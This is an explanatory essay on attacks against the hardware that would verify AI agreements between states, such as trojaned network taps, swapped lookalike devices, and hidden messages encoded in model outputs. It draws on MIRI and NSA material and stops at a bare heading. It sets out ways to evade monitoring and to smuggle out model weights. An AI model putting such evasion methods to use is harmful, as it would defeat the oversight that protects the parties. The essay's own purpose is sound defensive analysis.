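# Supply-chain and lifecycle attacks on the hardware that verifies AI agreements

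## What verification hardware is and when it can be attacked

Verification hardware is equipment that produces or checks evidence that a party to an agreement is complying with it. The agreements discussed here would limit how states train and use large AI models, and the equipment would sit in the data centres where those models run. Much of it has been proposed but not yet built. Like other hardware, it must be handled by many people before it works, and any of them can tamper with it without touching its software.

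*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument familiar from arms control, that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because it could fall behind by holding back alone. Monitoring from outside gives little assurance, since locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, and testing a company's public chatbot misses any model it runs in private. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them, which is why there is interest in devices that stay on site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, and one of its schemes depends on building and installing narrow-purpose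 verification hardware.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the mere suspicion that someone has subverted the monitoring could undermine it. States that did not trust the devices might then have to reveal everything their AI chips are running, or give up the chips' economic benefit by switching them off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off.

In computer security, the two parties are called the prover and the verifier. The prover owns and operates the monitored facility and must show that it complies. The verifier demands evidence of compliance and relies on it. In a treaty between two powers, each would be the prover for its own facilities and the verifier for the other's. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the worst case, in which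 each party is a government acting together with all its domestic companies.

### The main kinds of device

A network tap copies the traffic on a data link so that someone can record or check it. It can sit on the links between the data centre and the outside world, or on the much busier links between the machines inside. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre they monitor, and optical taps inside it roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. These figures cover only parts, not the guards and cameras that keep anyone from bypassing the taps. The tap computes a hash of the copied traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and sends the hash out while the prover keeps the data. The verifier would not normally see the traffic itself, but can later pick some hashes and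 demand the data behind them.

Evaluation computers then do the checking. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters" in which the verifier supplies and guards the machines while the prover controls what information leaves the room, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Sensors take cruder measurements, such as power draw or temperature, that let an analyst estimate how much computing took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes cameras, which inspectors would probably install themselves and point at the chips to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

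Closer to the computation, engineers could attach a separate processor to each AI chip or server to check the data going in and out. The strictest versions would block forbidden work. Engineers could also use security features built into the AI chip itself, but then the same chip would both do the work and verify it.

### One tap, from design to scrap

Take an imagined tap that the verifier supplies for the fibre link out of the prover's data centre. Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, record an Intel engineer conceding that the industry has no standard list of the phases in a chip's supply chain. For a whole device, eight stages cover the ground:

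1. *Design.* The verifier's engineers draw the circuit, but not all of it. They use other firms' design software and buy in ready-made blocks of circuitry, so those suppliers have access too. If the parties share designs, the prover's engineers can read them.
2. *Fabrication.* Most chip designers own no factory and send their work to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order, often abroad. Foundry staff hold the full layout. Packaging workers then mount the silicon in its case.
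3. *Assembly.* A contractor fits the chips and optical parts to a board, and testers check the result. Somebody also loads the secret key with which the tap will sign its reports, and that person could keep a copy.
4. *Shipping.* Carriers, warehouse staff and customs officers handle the crate. Once it crosses the border, some of them work for the prover.
5. *Installation.* The prover's technicians know the building and the verifier's inspectors know the device, so both are likely to be in the room.
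6. *Operation.* The tap runs in a building the prover owns, on the prover's electricity. The verifier has its cameras and seals, and comes to look from time to time.
7. *Maintenance.* Parts fail. Every spare has its own history of design, fabrication and shipping, and every repair gives somebody a reason to open the case.
8. *Retirement.* Discarded chips often end up in new hardware. A party that keeps an old tap can also take it apart at leisure and prepare an attack on its successors.

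People at different stages can collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a way to rank the danger. It divides a chip's life into its own eight stages. Six come before delivery: concept, design, integration of bought-in parts, manufacturing, testing, and provisioning (loading keys and other data). The last two are deployment and end of life. For a given threat, the analyst identifies the stages that allow it, scores a conspiracy of all the relevant insiders at 10, and then removes one insider at a time.

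The white paper's main example is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit made during its design or manufacture. The conspirators are the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because a good trojan stays inactive until a very rare input triggers it, and the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose that input. A manufacturer has to fit extra parts into a finished layout, where they are easier to find. Testers cannot insert a trojan in this scheme, but the white paper still treats testing as critical because a corrupt tester can let infected chips through. The scale ranks the conspiracies but does not measure how much worse one is than another.

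The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. Rekhi and colleagues consider the user of a chip a strong adversary when the goal is to steal design secrets, because the user has a working copy to experiment on. The prover would have the same advantage with every tap in its building.

The white paper assumes ordinary commerce, where a buyer can hope that only some suppliers are corrupt. Baker and colleagues point out that under a state-level agreement, designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all collude on their government's orders. For the prover, a tap built entirely in the verifier's country starts at 10.

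### Four kinds of attack

The most far-reaching attack alters the design, because every tap built from it then has the fault. For example, a block of circuitry bought from a supplier could make the tap skip its recording whenever a certain rare pattern of bits goes by. Comparing a tap with its design would find nothing, since the two match. Somebody has to study the design itself closely enough to notice the extra function.

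An attacker can instead leave the design alone and alter the device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, mention swapping one piece of silicon for another inside a chip's package. Comparing the device with its design helps here, but only if someone opens the package, because the chip looks the same from outside.

Replacing the device with a lookalike makes even a perfect examination of the genuine one useless. Cankaya describes "impostor taps" that a dishonest verifier smuggles in among the others before installation. Even if the prover has checked the real taps thoroughly, it also needs to know that the tap in the rack is one of those it checked. Cankaya suggests keeping the taps, and the vehicles that carry them, under surveillance from end to end.

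Finally, a tap can work as designed and still miss a violation because somebody has altered its surroundings. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways data could travel around a tap, such as through hidden optical fibre or signals on the power cables. No inspection of the tap would reveal this, so the building itself needs defences, including metal enclosures, filters on the cables, and unannounced searches for unauthorised equipment. These don't need to stop every leak, because at five kilobits per second, copying out the weights (the learned numbers) of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

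### Opposite fears about the same device

The verifier worries that the device will report compliance when there is none, because the prover might forge or suppress the tap's reports or send traffic by another route. The prover worries that the device will leak its model weights, code and customers' data, since a rival may have supplied the device that reads all this traffic. Cankaya and colleagues require a single device to address both concerns. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's secrets. Some taps receive the traffic and send it on again, so they could also sabotage the prover by changing what they forward. Cankaya and colleagues list damaging the prover's cluster and poisoning a training run among a hostile verifier's possible aims.

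These fears call for conflicting precautions. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the prover scans the devices, takes apart a random sample, oversees their manufacture and limits what they can transmit. The verifier relies on suppliers it trusts and on tamper-evident cases, which show signs of interference. But a prover that opens a tap to look for a hidden transmitter could also alter it, and a seal that stops the prover from altering the tap also stops it from looking inside. Simple designs that both sides have studied would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

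Trust in a device is unilateral when only one party trusts it, usually the party that built it, and mutual when the prover and the verifier both do. A relying party is any party whose security depends on the device behaving as specified. For a tap, that can easily be both the prover and the verifier.

A verifier can establish unilateral trust by buying from suppliers it trusts, or by running the same computation on devices from several suppliers and comparing the answers. Mutual trust in one complicated chip is much harder to establish. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the known countermeasures from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the most critical chips. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*,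 Cankaya asks whether the parties could avoid this problem by building a mutually trusted device from unilaterally trusted processors. His design for a complete verification system depends on this being possible.

### Why hardware is harder to check and repair than software

Flaws in transistors, unlike flaws in software, can't be corrected by sending out an update. Firmware, the low-level software stored inside a device, can sometimes be updated, but some of it sits in read-only memory that the factory writes once. In the extreme case, the chips themselves have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A tap is far cheaper to replace, which is a good argument for putting verification in separate devices rather than in the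 AI chips, although the new tap would come through the same supply chain as the old one.

A flaw in a chip is also harder to find than one in software. Anyone with a copy of a program can compare it with the original bit by bit. To compare a chip with its layout, a laboratory strips off as many as 100 layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. This process, called destructive inspection, destroys the chip, so the one installed in the data centre is always one that hasn't been inspected this way. Routine factory tests don't solve this problem, because they check whether a chip does what its designer intended and seldom whether it does anything else.

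Many chips support attestation, which uses a key held in the chip's hardware to sign a statement about the device's identity and the software it runs. But the firmware that produces the statement also has to report on itself, and malicious firmware might report nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking for this may require physically reading the memory chip, though they still expect attestation to catch cruder tampering. Even an accurate statement covers only software, so it would not reveal extra circuitry. A lookalike device with a stolen key could also sign as convincingly as the original.

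### An attacker who must not be caught

These difficulties might make verification hardware unworkable against an attacker who didn't care about being caught, but a state that cheats on an agreement it has signed needs the cheating to stay hidden. Computer scientists call such an attacker a covert adversary, meaning one who will cheat only if the chance and consequences of being caught are low enough. As MIRI observes, this attacker loses if it is caught once, whereas in most computer security one mistake can lose the defender everything. The defender can therefore keep adding checks, even imperfect ones, until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

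The deterrent has weak points. Cankaya notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and then use only the methods that worked. He also raises the problem of attribution. A hash mismatch may mean that the prover cheated or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, and a prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction loses little by being detected. A foreign component inside a tap is harder to explain as a malfunction, but by the time an inspector finds it, a foundry, an assembler, a shipping company and two governments may all have handled the tap, and each can blame the others.

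## A 2026 design for checking AI data centres between rivals

Cankaya's paper for MIRI describes a whole checking system, from the taps in a rival's data centre to the verdict of an audit. He calls it a working draft and published it partly to get corrections from engineers and policy specialists. *If you can't trust then verify*, a later introduction to the scheme, includes his request that readers treat the scheme as a proposal with many pieces that still need extensive work.

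Suppose the United States and China agree that companies may run only approved AI models, and may not use them for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A system that could catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training. He therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every computation a model performs. He also wants equipment that the parties can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

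### From network traffic to a verdict

The tap sits on the link that carries requests to the AI servers and answers out. Its circuit does one fixed job and runs no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit. It reads just enough of each packet to find the contents, hashes the contents in groups, and sends out the hashes. Each party records when the hashes arrive, because the last digits of a timestamp added by the tap could carry a hidden message. The prover, which keeps the data, may supply a list of which hashes belong to which file. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

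The prover needs to know that only hashes leave the building, so the fibre that carries them passes through a splitter, a piece of fused glass that divides the light into identical copies. One copy goes to the prover, which recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and would notice anything extra. The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it on its own schedule. The prover could alter the hashes at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

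Splitters contain no logic, and Cankaya expects inspectors from both sides to be able to check one with a microscope. If they can only be sure by destroying it, he wants technicians to be able to replace it immediately, so that inspectors could take any splitter they choose to a laboratory.

When the verifier demands the data behind a random selection of hashes, the data go to at least three evaluation computers in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. One is trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The computers come from different supply chains and run different software. Each receives the same inputs, checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and looks for violations. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both the prover and the verifier see it.

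Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully check. Cankaya proposes pairing each simple trusted computer with a fast untrusted one. The simple computer passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so a corrupted fast chip can't simply return the expected output.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the prover may have lied or something may have broken, and the parties investigate. They also investigate if the evaluation computers disagree. A dishonest device could cause disagreements on purpose and leak one bit of information each time, so the parties would agree on how many to tolerate.

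All this depends on the three computers being independent. If they share a flaw, they can give the same wrong answer. Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers that compare results, but mostly to catch accidental faults. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on processors that may contain trojans. That design called for physically diverse processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

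### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

Cankaya divides physical inspection into three lists. He describes them as assertions based on his research and conversations with security experts, and asks readers to say where they disagree.

Inspectors and sensors monitor these things continuously:

- who enters or leaves the data centre, and which devices they handle while inside
- whether the prover's servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals (the verifier's sensors measure this, but can send the verifier nothing except an alarm)
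- the cabling of the taps and of the verifier's other sensors
- the perimeter around the building

They inspect these occasionally, by random sample:

- every analogue component that security depends on, including the splitters and the one-way links
- whether the verifier's analogue sensors behave as specified, which both parties check
- who made a given tap or evaluation computer: the prover, the verifier or someone else
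- any anti-tamper seals

These stay untrusted even after inspection:

- any chip that processes information, unless the relying party fabricated and assembled it domestically
- any software that the relying party did not make domestically, unless someone can formally prove that it is correct

The rule about chips is so strict that a verifier could examine a foreign processor for months and still have no reason to rely on it. It also means that inspectors only have to find out where a chip came from, rather than look inside the silicon, which would be impossible. But a label or a seal is only indirect evidence of a chip's origin.

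To break a correctly installed system, an attacker would have to find a flaw that open testing had missed, in devices that are either analogue or very simple. Cankaya thinks an attacker may prefer to attack the supply chain or the construction work, or to reach a deployed device and replace or modify it. He expects the main defences to be physical security and random inspections. Seals help, but he doubts that anyone will soon have full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary, so he also wants cameras, sensors or even guards to watch the equipment while it runs. Guards and inspectors are also targets, so the prover might insist that every inspection team include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

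Cankaya gives no further detail on these defences. His step-by-step account starts with a system that is already running, and he treats secure setup as out of scope. He lists as open questions how to install the taps and the evaluation computers securely and how to supply them with power. The power supply matters because he counts power lines, along with radio, among the routes that could carry the most data past a tap. He also asks what device should feed data into the evaluation room, since it would act before the splitters send copies to the three computers. He has not settled how to protect the link that carries hashes to the verifier, where a prover might try to drop messages.

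### Why the design has to cover the whole lifecycle

Cankaya observes that a reference architecture must specify how to secure each step of the lifecycle as well as the deployed system. He doesn't spell out the argument, but most of it is implicit in the rest of his paper:

1. The verifier learns what happens in the data centre through particular devices, so its assurance can be no better than those devices. The prover depends on a few devices of its own.
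2. How a device behaves when it starts work depends on what everyone who handled it did beforehand. Every later repair brings in new people and new parts.
3. For complicated chips, inspecting the finished device can't settle whether all those people were honest.
4. The adversary can reach the device at some stage. The verifier's tap, for one, spends its working life in a building the adversary owns.
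5. The checks in the running system won't expose every device that somebody altered or replaced.

If all of this is true, a design that describes only the running system leaves out conditions its security depends on. If the data centre is well guarded and the warehouse is not, an attacker will target the hardware while it is in the warehouse.

There is good evidence that inspection has limits. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so a state could take dozens apart and still not be certain about the next one. This limit applies only to chips above a certain complexity. Laboratories can reliably image old single-layer chips with large features, so designers could make inspection of a tap more useful by keeping its chips simple.

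According to a footnote in the same report, random inspection constrains a cheater who must modify many devices, but it can't protect a system that a single modified device can defeat. It might therefore work for AI chips used in a secret training run. It probably doesn't work for taps on the outer link, since one bad tap could let the forbidden results out. This is a problem for Cankaya, who relies on random inspection as one of his main defences. An obvious remedy is to inspect every boundary tap, which should be practical because a data centre needs far fewer of them than AI chips.

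Against a covert adversary, each stage needs only enough risk of detection that an attack there isn't worth it. A reference architecture can't leave shipping and installation to ordinary purchasing rules, because the rules needed depend on the design. The architect decides who supplies each device, who relies on it and what happens if somebody swaps it, and those decisions determine which shipments need guarding.

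### Does avoiding jointly trusted chips solve the problem?

Another objection is that cross-checking makes a device's history irrelevant. Cankaya and colleagues come close to arguing this in their April 2026 paper, which describes a Secure Gateway Device for the boundary of a data centre. They cite Ilhan and colleagues on how hard chips are to check, and propose a design that needs no chip trusted by both sides. They write that this "sidesteps this entire class of supply-chain integrity problems". Cankaya's remark about the lifecycle comes from the later working paper.

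In the gateway's first step, a component called an active warden rewrites any part of a packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message, such as the port number, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be random and neither party may choose them, so each party supplies a device that generates random numbers. Both devices commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two. In the second step, a processor that the verifier relies on hashes the packets' contents, and the hashes pass the prover's splitter and re-timing equipment on their way out.

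Most of the components already exist, but the whole device still needs practical testing. The team's Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The claim holds up well for the prover. Even if the verifier hid a trojan in the tap at the design stage and the prover never found it, the tap would still have to get the stolen secrets out of the building. Its fibre runs past the prover's equipment, which compares everything the tap sends with what it should send. Cankaya says in a footnote that even a fully successful attack on the taps would not defeat the system, because the prover would catch the leak. This is true whether the verifier corrupted the tap in the factory or in the crate. The prover still has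 to block radio and other side routes, but it can do that without knowing the tap's history.

A dishonest prover is a harder case than the dishonest verifier in the footnote, because the device that the verifier relies on sits in the prover's building. If the prover replaces the hash processor with a lookalike that sends no hashes, the verifier will notice. If the lookalike sends made-up hashes, the prover will fail the first time the verifier demands the data behind one. Cankaya finds this reassuring, because an attacker must make the verifier's hardware produce outputs that will survive later audits, rather than just switch it off.

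But a lookalike could avoid making anything up by hashing all the ordinary traffic correctly and skipping the packets that carry forbidden results. The prover would have the right data for every hash the verifier received, and the evaluation computers would re-run legitimate work and get matching, correct results. Cankaya points out that auditors can return to old records with better software, so an attacker has to guess what future software will look for. That helps when the evidence is in the record, but the skipped packets would never have been recorded.

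The prover's cross-check doesn't help here either, because it compares the tap's hashes with the prover's own, and a cheating prover won't report that some are missing. The verifier's device also wouldn't catch the prover's re-timing equipment altering hashes on the way out, because the lookalike has replaced that device.

The random-number generators have a similar weakness. If the prover replaced the verifier's generator, it would control both halves of each supposedly random value and could use the rewritten headers to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one such header field could carry about 15 bits per connection that the data centre opens. At a thousand connections a second, that is about 160 megabytes a day. Audits would be unlikely to detect these messages, because the gateway hashes only the packets' contents, not their headers.

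The Secure Gateway Device removes the need for both parties to trust the same chip, but each party must still trust its own. Cankaya and colleagues mark in their diagrams of the gateway which components the verifier relies on and which the prover relies on. They say they have sidestepped threats that include swapping one piece of silicon for another inside a package. A prover with a few undisturbed hours in its own building could make such a swap in the verifier's hash processor.

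The simplest way to make a replaced tap easier to catch is to add a second tap, from a different source, that reads the same light. It would hash the packets that the lookalike skipped, so the two sets of hashes would differ. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several separate devices with different supply chains. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests three devices, from the prover, the verifier and a credible third party, with an automatic alert to everyone if the devices' results differ. The prover would then have to replace two devices without anyone noticing. Cankaya still lists building an alarm channel that a hostile state can't block as an open problem.

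The verifier could also check the identity of its tap. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes cryptographic "liveness pings", which a device answers every few seconds using a secret key stored in its hardware. A lookalike without the key couldn't answer. The scheme fails if the prover has copied the key. To guard against this, the report suggests verifying the supply chain and installing the device in front of inspectors.

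The verifier can also check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running, which Cankaya calls resource accounting. A forbidden job uses chip time, which the prover would have to disguise as idleness or other work. A skipped packet doesn't defeat this check, but Cankaya can say little about how well it works because the relevant research is still unpublished.

Resource accounting also needs a complete list of chips, because a prover with enough secret chips would have no need to tamper with a tap. When Cankaya posted the working paper on the LessWrong forum, a reader objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could work together to build a data centre the verifier didn't know about. The reader argued that the two sides need, at a minimum, a method of tracking chips that they both trust. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem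 and said he had treated it as out of scope.

Even without secret chips, a prover might have easier options than replacing a tap. AI models generate text partly at random, and the prover could steer that randomness to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (roughly, per word) could get through even if auditors re-ran the work. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this would total 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Few attackers would have reason to replace a tap until this gap is closed.

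Making re-runs match exactly would close the hidden-message route. One forum reader doubted that this was practical, since a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would spoil the match. Cankaya replied that AI models running under fixed conditions usually give identical results, and that he had tested this himself. The reader conceded the point for running models but not for training them. If Cankaya is right, exact re-runs would make the hidden-message route much less useful, and tampering with hardware would become more attractive by comparison.

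Forum readers also worried about false alarms. The programs that judge whether a model's outputs break the rules will sometimes be wrong, and a cheater could stay within the normal error rate until the verifier learned to dismiss anomalies. The same could happen with a tap that occasionally produces a wrong hash. The easiest way to check whether the tap is fake is to remove it and establish who made it. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to handle such disputes, but has not designed a procedure.

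### Off-the-shelf parts and domestic chips

Cankaya says the parties could in principle build the system from parts already on sale, which is how he hopes to have it running within months. He also says a relying party should trust no chip made abroad. The two positions are compatible only for parts that nobody needs to trust, such as the fast AI chips that re-run a computation without seeing the claimed output. He concedes that the parties may need custom hardware for the small trusted computers that supervise those chips.

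The taps are more difficult. The hash processor would probably be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture. Stock exchanges already monitor traffic with FPGA-based taps, and Deutsche Börse has used 60 of them in Frankfurt. A suitable chip costs about $4,000 or less. But an exchange can choose its supplier and guard its equipment, while a verifier's tap has to resist tampering inside a rival's building.

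Cankaya and colleagues argue that FPGAs are inherently safer against supply-chain attacks, because the manufacturer can't know in advance what circuit the user will load. They note exceptions, such as the connections in and out of the chip, which have fixed positions. They also want to publish the gateway's full specification, which would weaken this protection. A manufacturer filling a later order would then have a good idea what the chips were for, though the user would still decide where on the chip each function went. The argument also covers only attacks at the factory, not the replacement of a finished device.

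Before a tap can hash anything, a transceiver has to turn light into electrical bits. At data-centre speeds this takes a sophisticated signal processor, which is itself a chip that processes information. If the signal processor dropped or changed certain packets, even an uncompromised hash processor would hash the wrong data. A domestic hash processor behind a foreign transceiver therefore doesn't satisfy Cankaya's rule. He acknowledges that securing the supply chain for such signal processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies need to trust the result. That seems hard to fit into a schedule of weeks or months, unless a country already has a stock of them.

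The most plausible compromise is to read the rule as a ban on relying solely on one foreign chip. If two taps used transceivers from unrelated suppliers, an attacker would have to corrupt both transceivers and make them miss the same packets. The verifier still wouldn't trust either transceiver, but would only have to assume that the two suppliers hadn't both given in to the same government. This is weaker than domestic manufacture, but much quicker to arrange, and states without a chip industry may have no other option.

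Another option is to use slower parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that devices outside the AI chip don't generally need the most advanced manufacturing, and suggests that rival states could make them together in older factories. The report leaves open whether such parts could handle a data centre's traffic and, if not, how best to arrange them.

One forum reader would postpone the problem by starting with coarse measurements that cloud providers already collect, using them to distinguish training from ordinary use and decide where to send inspectors. This needs almost no new hardware, but the measurements come from the prover's own equipment, so a verifier would have even less reason to trust them than to trust the hashes from a foreign tap.

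### A data centre that both sides can trust

Cankaya puts the evaluation computers in a room inside the prover's data centre so that sensitive data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The room might hold as few as three server racks, which makes it practical to guard very closely. It would need that protection because the verifier's machines there handle model weights and customers' data, and a leak of just a few bits could matter. He also considers building fewer rooms and sharing them between data centres, which would leave fewer places to guard but require a secure way to move the data.

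*Verification for International AI Governance* prefers a separate data centre under neutral control, perhaps run by a third country or an international institution. The prover and the verifier would both inspect and monitor it, and nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data if the site came under attack. A neutral site removes the prover's advantage of owning the building, but both parties would have to send equipment and staff to a third country and protect them on the way.

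The report describes how to equip such a building in more detail than Cankaya does. Inspectors would work intensively at the start, checking that the building matches its plans and that every device and connection is the expected one. Afterwards, cameras, acoustic sensors and other detectors would monitor for tampering, while guards controlled the entrances. Inspectors would return at random times, when one side demanded it, or when the operator wanted to change something. Repairs could take up much of their time, since AI chips often fail. The report recommends having an inspector present during repairs and calls for research into how much this would slow them down.

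It is less clear where the chips would come from. The neutral data centre would use confidential computing, a security feature of some commercial AI chips that hides data even from whoever operates the machine. According to the same report, nobody can fully check such advanced chips after manufacture. It also warns that Nvidia did not design the feature on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The parties might want to make the chips together, but the report calls joint manufacture of advanced chips by rivals another open problem. Cankaya avoids the question by letting each side bring its own machines. He advises the field to put very little effort into processors that two rivals both trust, partly because decades of work on nuclear arms control produced only extremely minimal ones.

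Older chips might be good enough for an evaluation centre. Cankaya notes that the centre can be slow because it re-runs only a small sample of the work and has no customers waiting for answers. He also argues that auditors can reproduce an AI chip's arithmetic exactly in software on other hardware. If so, the parties could consider simpler chips that they can inspect or make together, though someone would still have to measure how slow the re-runs would be and how many the verifier needs.

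*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the idea more narrowly, to re-run part of a data centre's declared work and confirm that the data centre isn't hiding a large training run. It defines a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties are confident won't leak sensitive information about that work. This meets the prover's main concern, but a verifier also needs to know that the machines give correct answers. Computers in a data centre that leaks nothing could still approve everything they check. The paper calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the projects that must start early.

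The same report does describe something close to lifecycle security for the AI chips themselves. Inspectors would locate the chips at a known starting point, for example by monitoring the factory, and then keep them under observation. The parties could do the same for evaluation computers, which should be easier because there are far fewer of them to follow.

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, although the main technical obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Taking over an existing building instead might save little time, because the parties would have to verify every inch of it.

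## The US embassy in Moscow: altered typewriters and an altered building

A state that hosts another country's equipment has many chances to tamper with it, as the Soviet Union did at the US embassy in Moscow. From about 1976, Soviet agents hid transmitters in typewriters bound for the embassy. A few years later, Soviet contractors built listening devices into the structure of the embassy's new office building. The Americans replaced their most sensitive typewriters within a year of learning of the danger, but they couldn't move into the new building until 2000.

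### Sixteen typewriters

In August 1983 the US National Security Agency (NSA) learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the implant and assumed the Soviets would not have developed something so elaborate for a single target. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, according to Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), the NSA's published history of the affair. The plan was to replace almost everything in the Moscow embassy that plugged into a wall socket and examine the old equipment at NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland.

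The NSA eventually found implants in sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters, thirteen in Moscow and three in the consulate in Leningrad. A Selectric prints with a ball embossed with characters. Each keystroke moves a set of metal latches that turn and tilt the ball, with a different combination of movements for each character. The Soviets replaced six of the latches with versions that had a strong magnet in the tip, and hid sensors in a metal bar that ran along the machine. The implant turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so some characters shared a code, but NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could probably have used the laws of probability to recover the text.

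NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. According to Maneki, this most likely happened while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and investigators found no sign that any American had helped. Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, described the typewriters as an unsecured shipment in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990). The earliest altered machine went to Moscow in October 1976, so the operation ran for about eight years. The last four arrived in January 1984, a month before Reagan approved the search.

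John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets couldn't control where in the embassy a typewriter would end up, "so they bugged as many as they could". An attacker who intercepts a crate of network taps would have an easier job, since every tap is going to a link that matters. The verifier could restore some of that uncertainty by sending more taps than it needs and choosing at the site which ones to install.

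### Inspections that missed the implants

American security teams had searched the embassy repeatedly during those eight years. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and its radio receivers couldn't register such short bursts. The Soviets hid the signal by broadcasting in the same band as their television stations, and could switch the implants off by remote control when a search team was in the area. They also fitted a filter against a type of detector the Americans used to find hidden electronics. Maneki infers that the Soviets knew how the teams worked.

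The Americans came close to discovering the implants in 1978, when inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney but couldn't work out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters the same year. He assumed that any implant would draw on the machine's own power, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that started it. According to Maneki, he found nothing because the implants of the time ran on batteries. That may not be the whole explanation, because her list of shipments includes one mains-powered machine sent to Moscow in November 1977. Either way, an inspector who X-rays only the places where he expects a change will miss changes made elsewhere.

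### Replacing ten tons of equipment

Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams staff obtained often didn't match the machines. The NSA could find only 50 of the 250 typewriters the embassy needed, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas and left the others in use. Inspectors later found seven of the altered machines still at the embassy.

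At Fort Meade, technicians tested each replacement, X-rayed it, took it apart and recorded anything unusual, so they could compare it with these records when it came back from Moscow. They coated some components with a material that would show tampering. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce, and closed the crates with staples and seals that had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door. Couriers flew with the shipment to Germany, where American guards watched it in a warehouse until it could go on to Moscow in stages.

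After the first day of deliveries the Soviets cut the power to the embassy's lift, supposedly for maintenance, and staff had to carry most of the ten tons by hand. The team set up alarms in the attic where the equipment stayed overnight and ran wires down to the Marine guards. About eleven tons went back to Fort Meade. As far as the NSA could tell, nobody had interfered with either shipment.

A verifier could use most of these precautions when shipping its taps, but the NSA had two advantages that a verifier would lack. The crates travelled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs officers could not inspect, whereas a prover would insist on examining some of the taps and could tamper with them in the process. The NSA also kept its purpose secret, even from most of the embassy's staff, who thought they were getting an upgrade. Under an agreement, the prover would probably know when each delivery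 was due and what was in it.

### Comparison with an untouched machine

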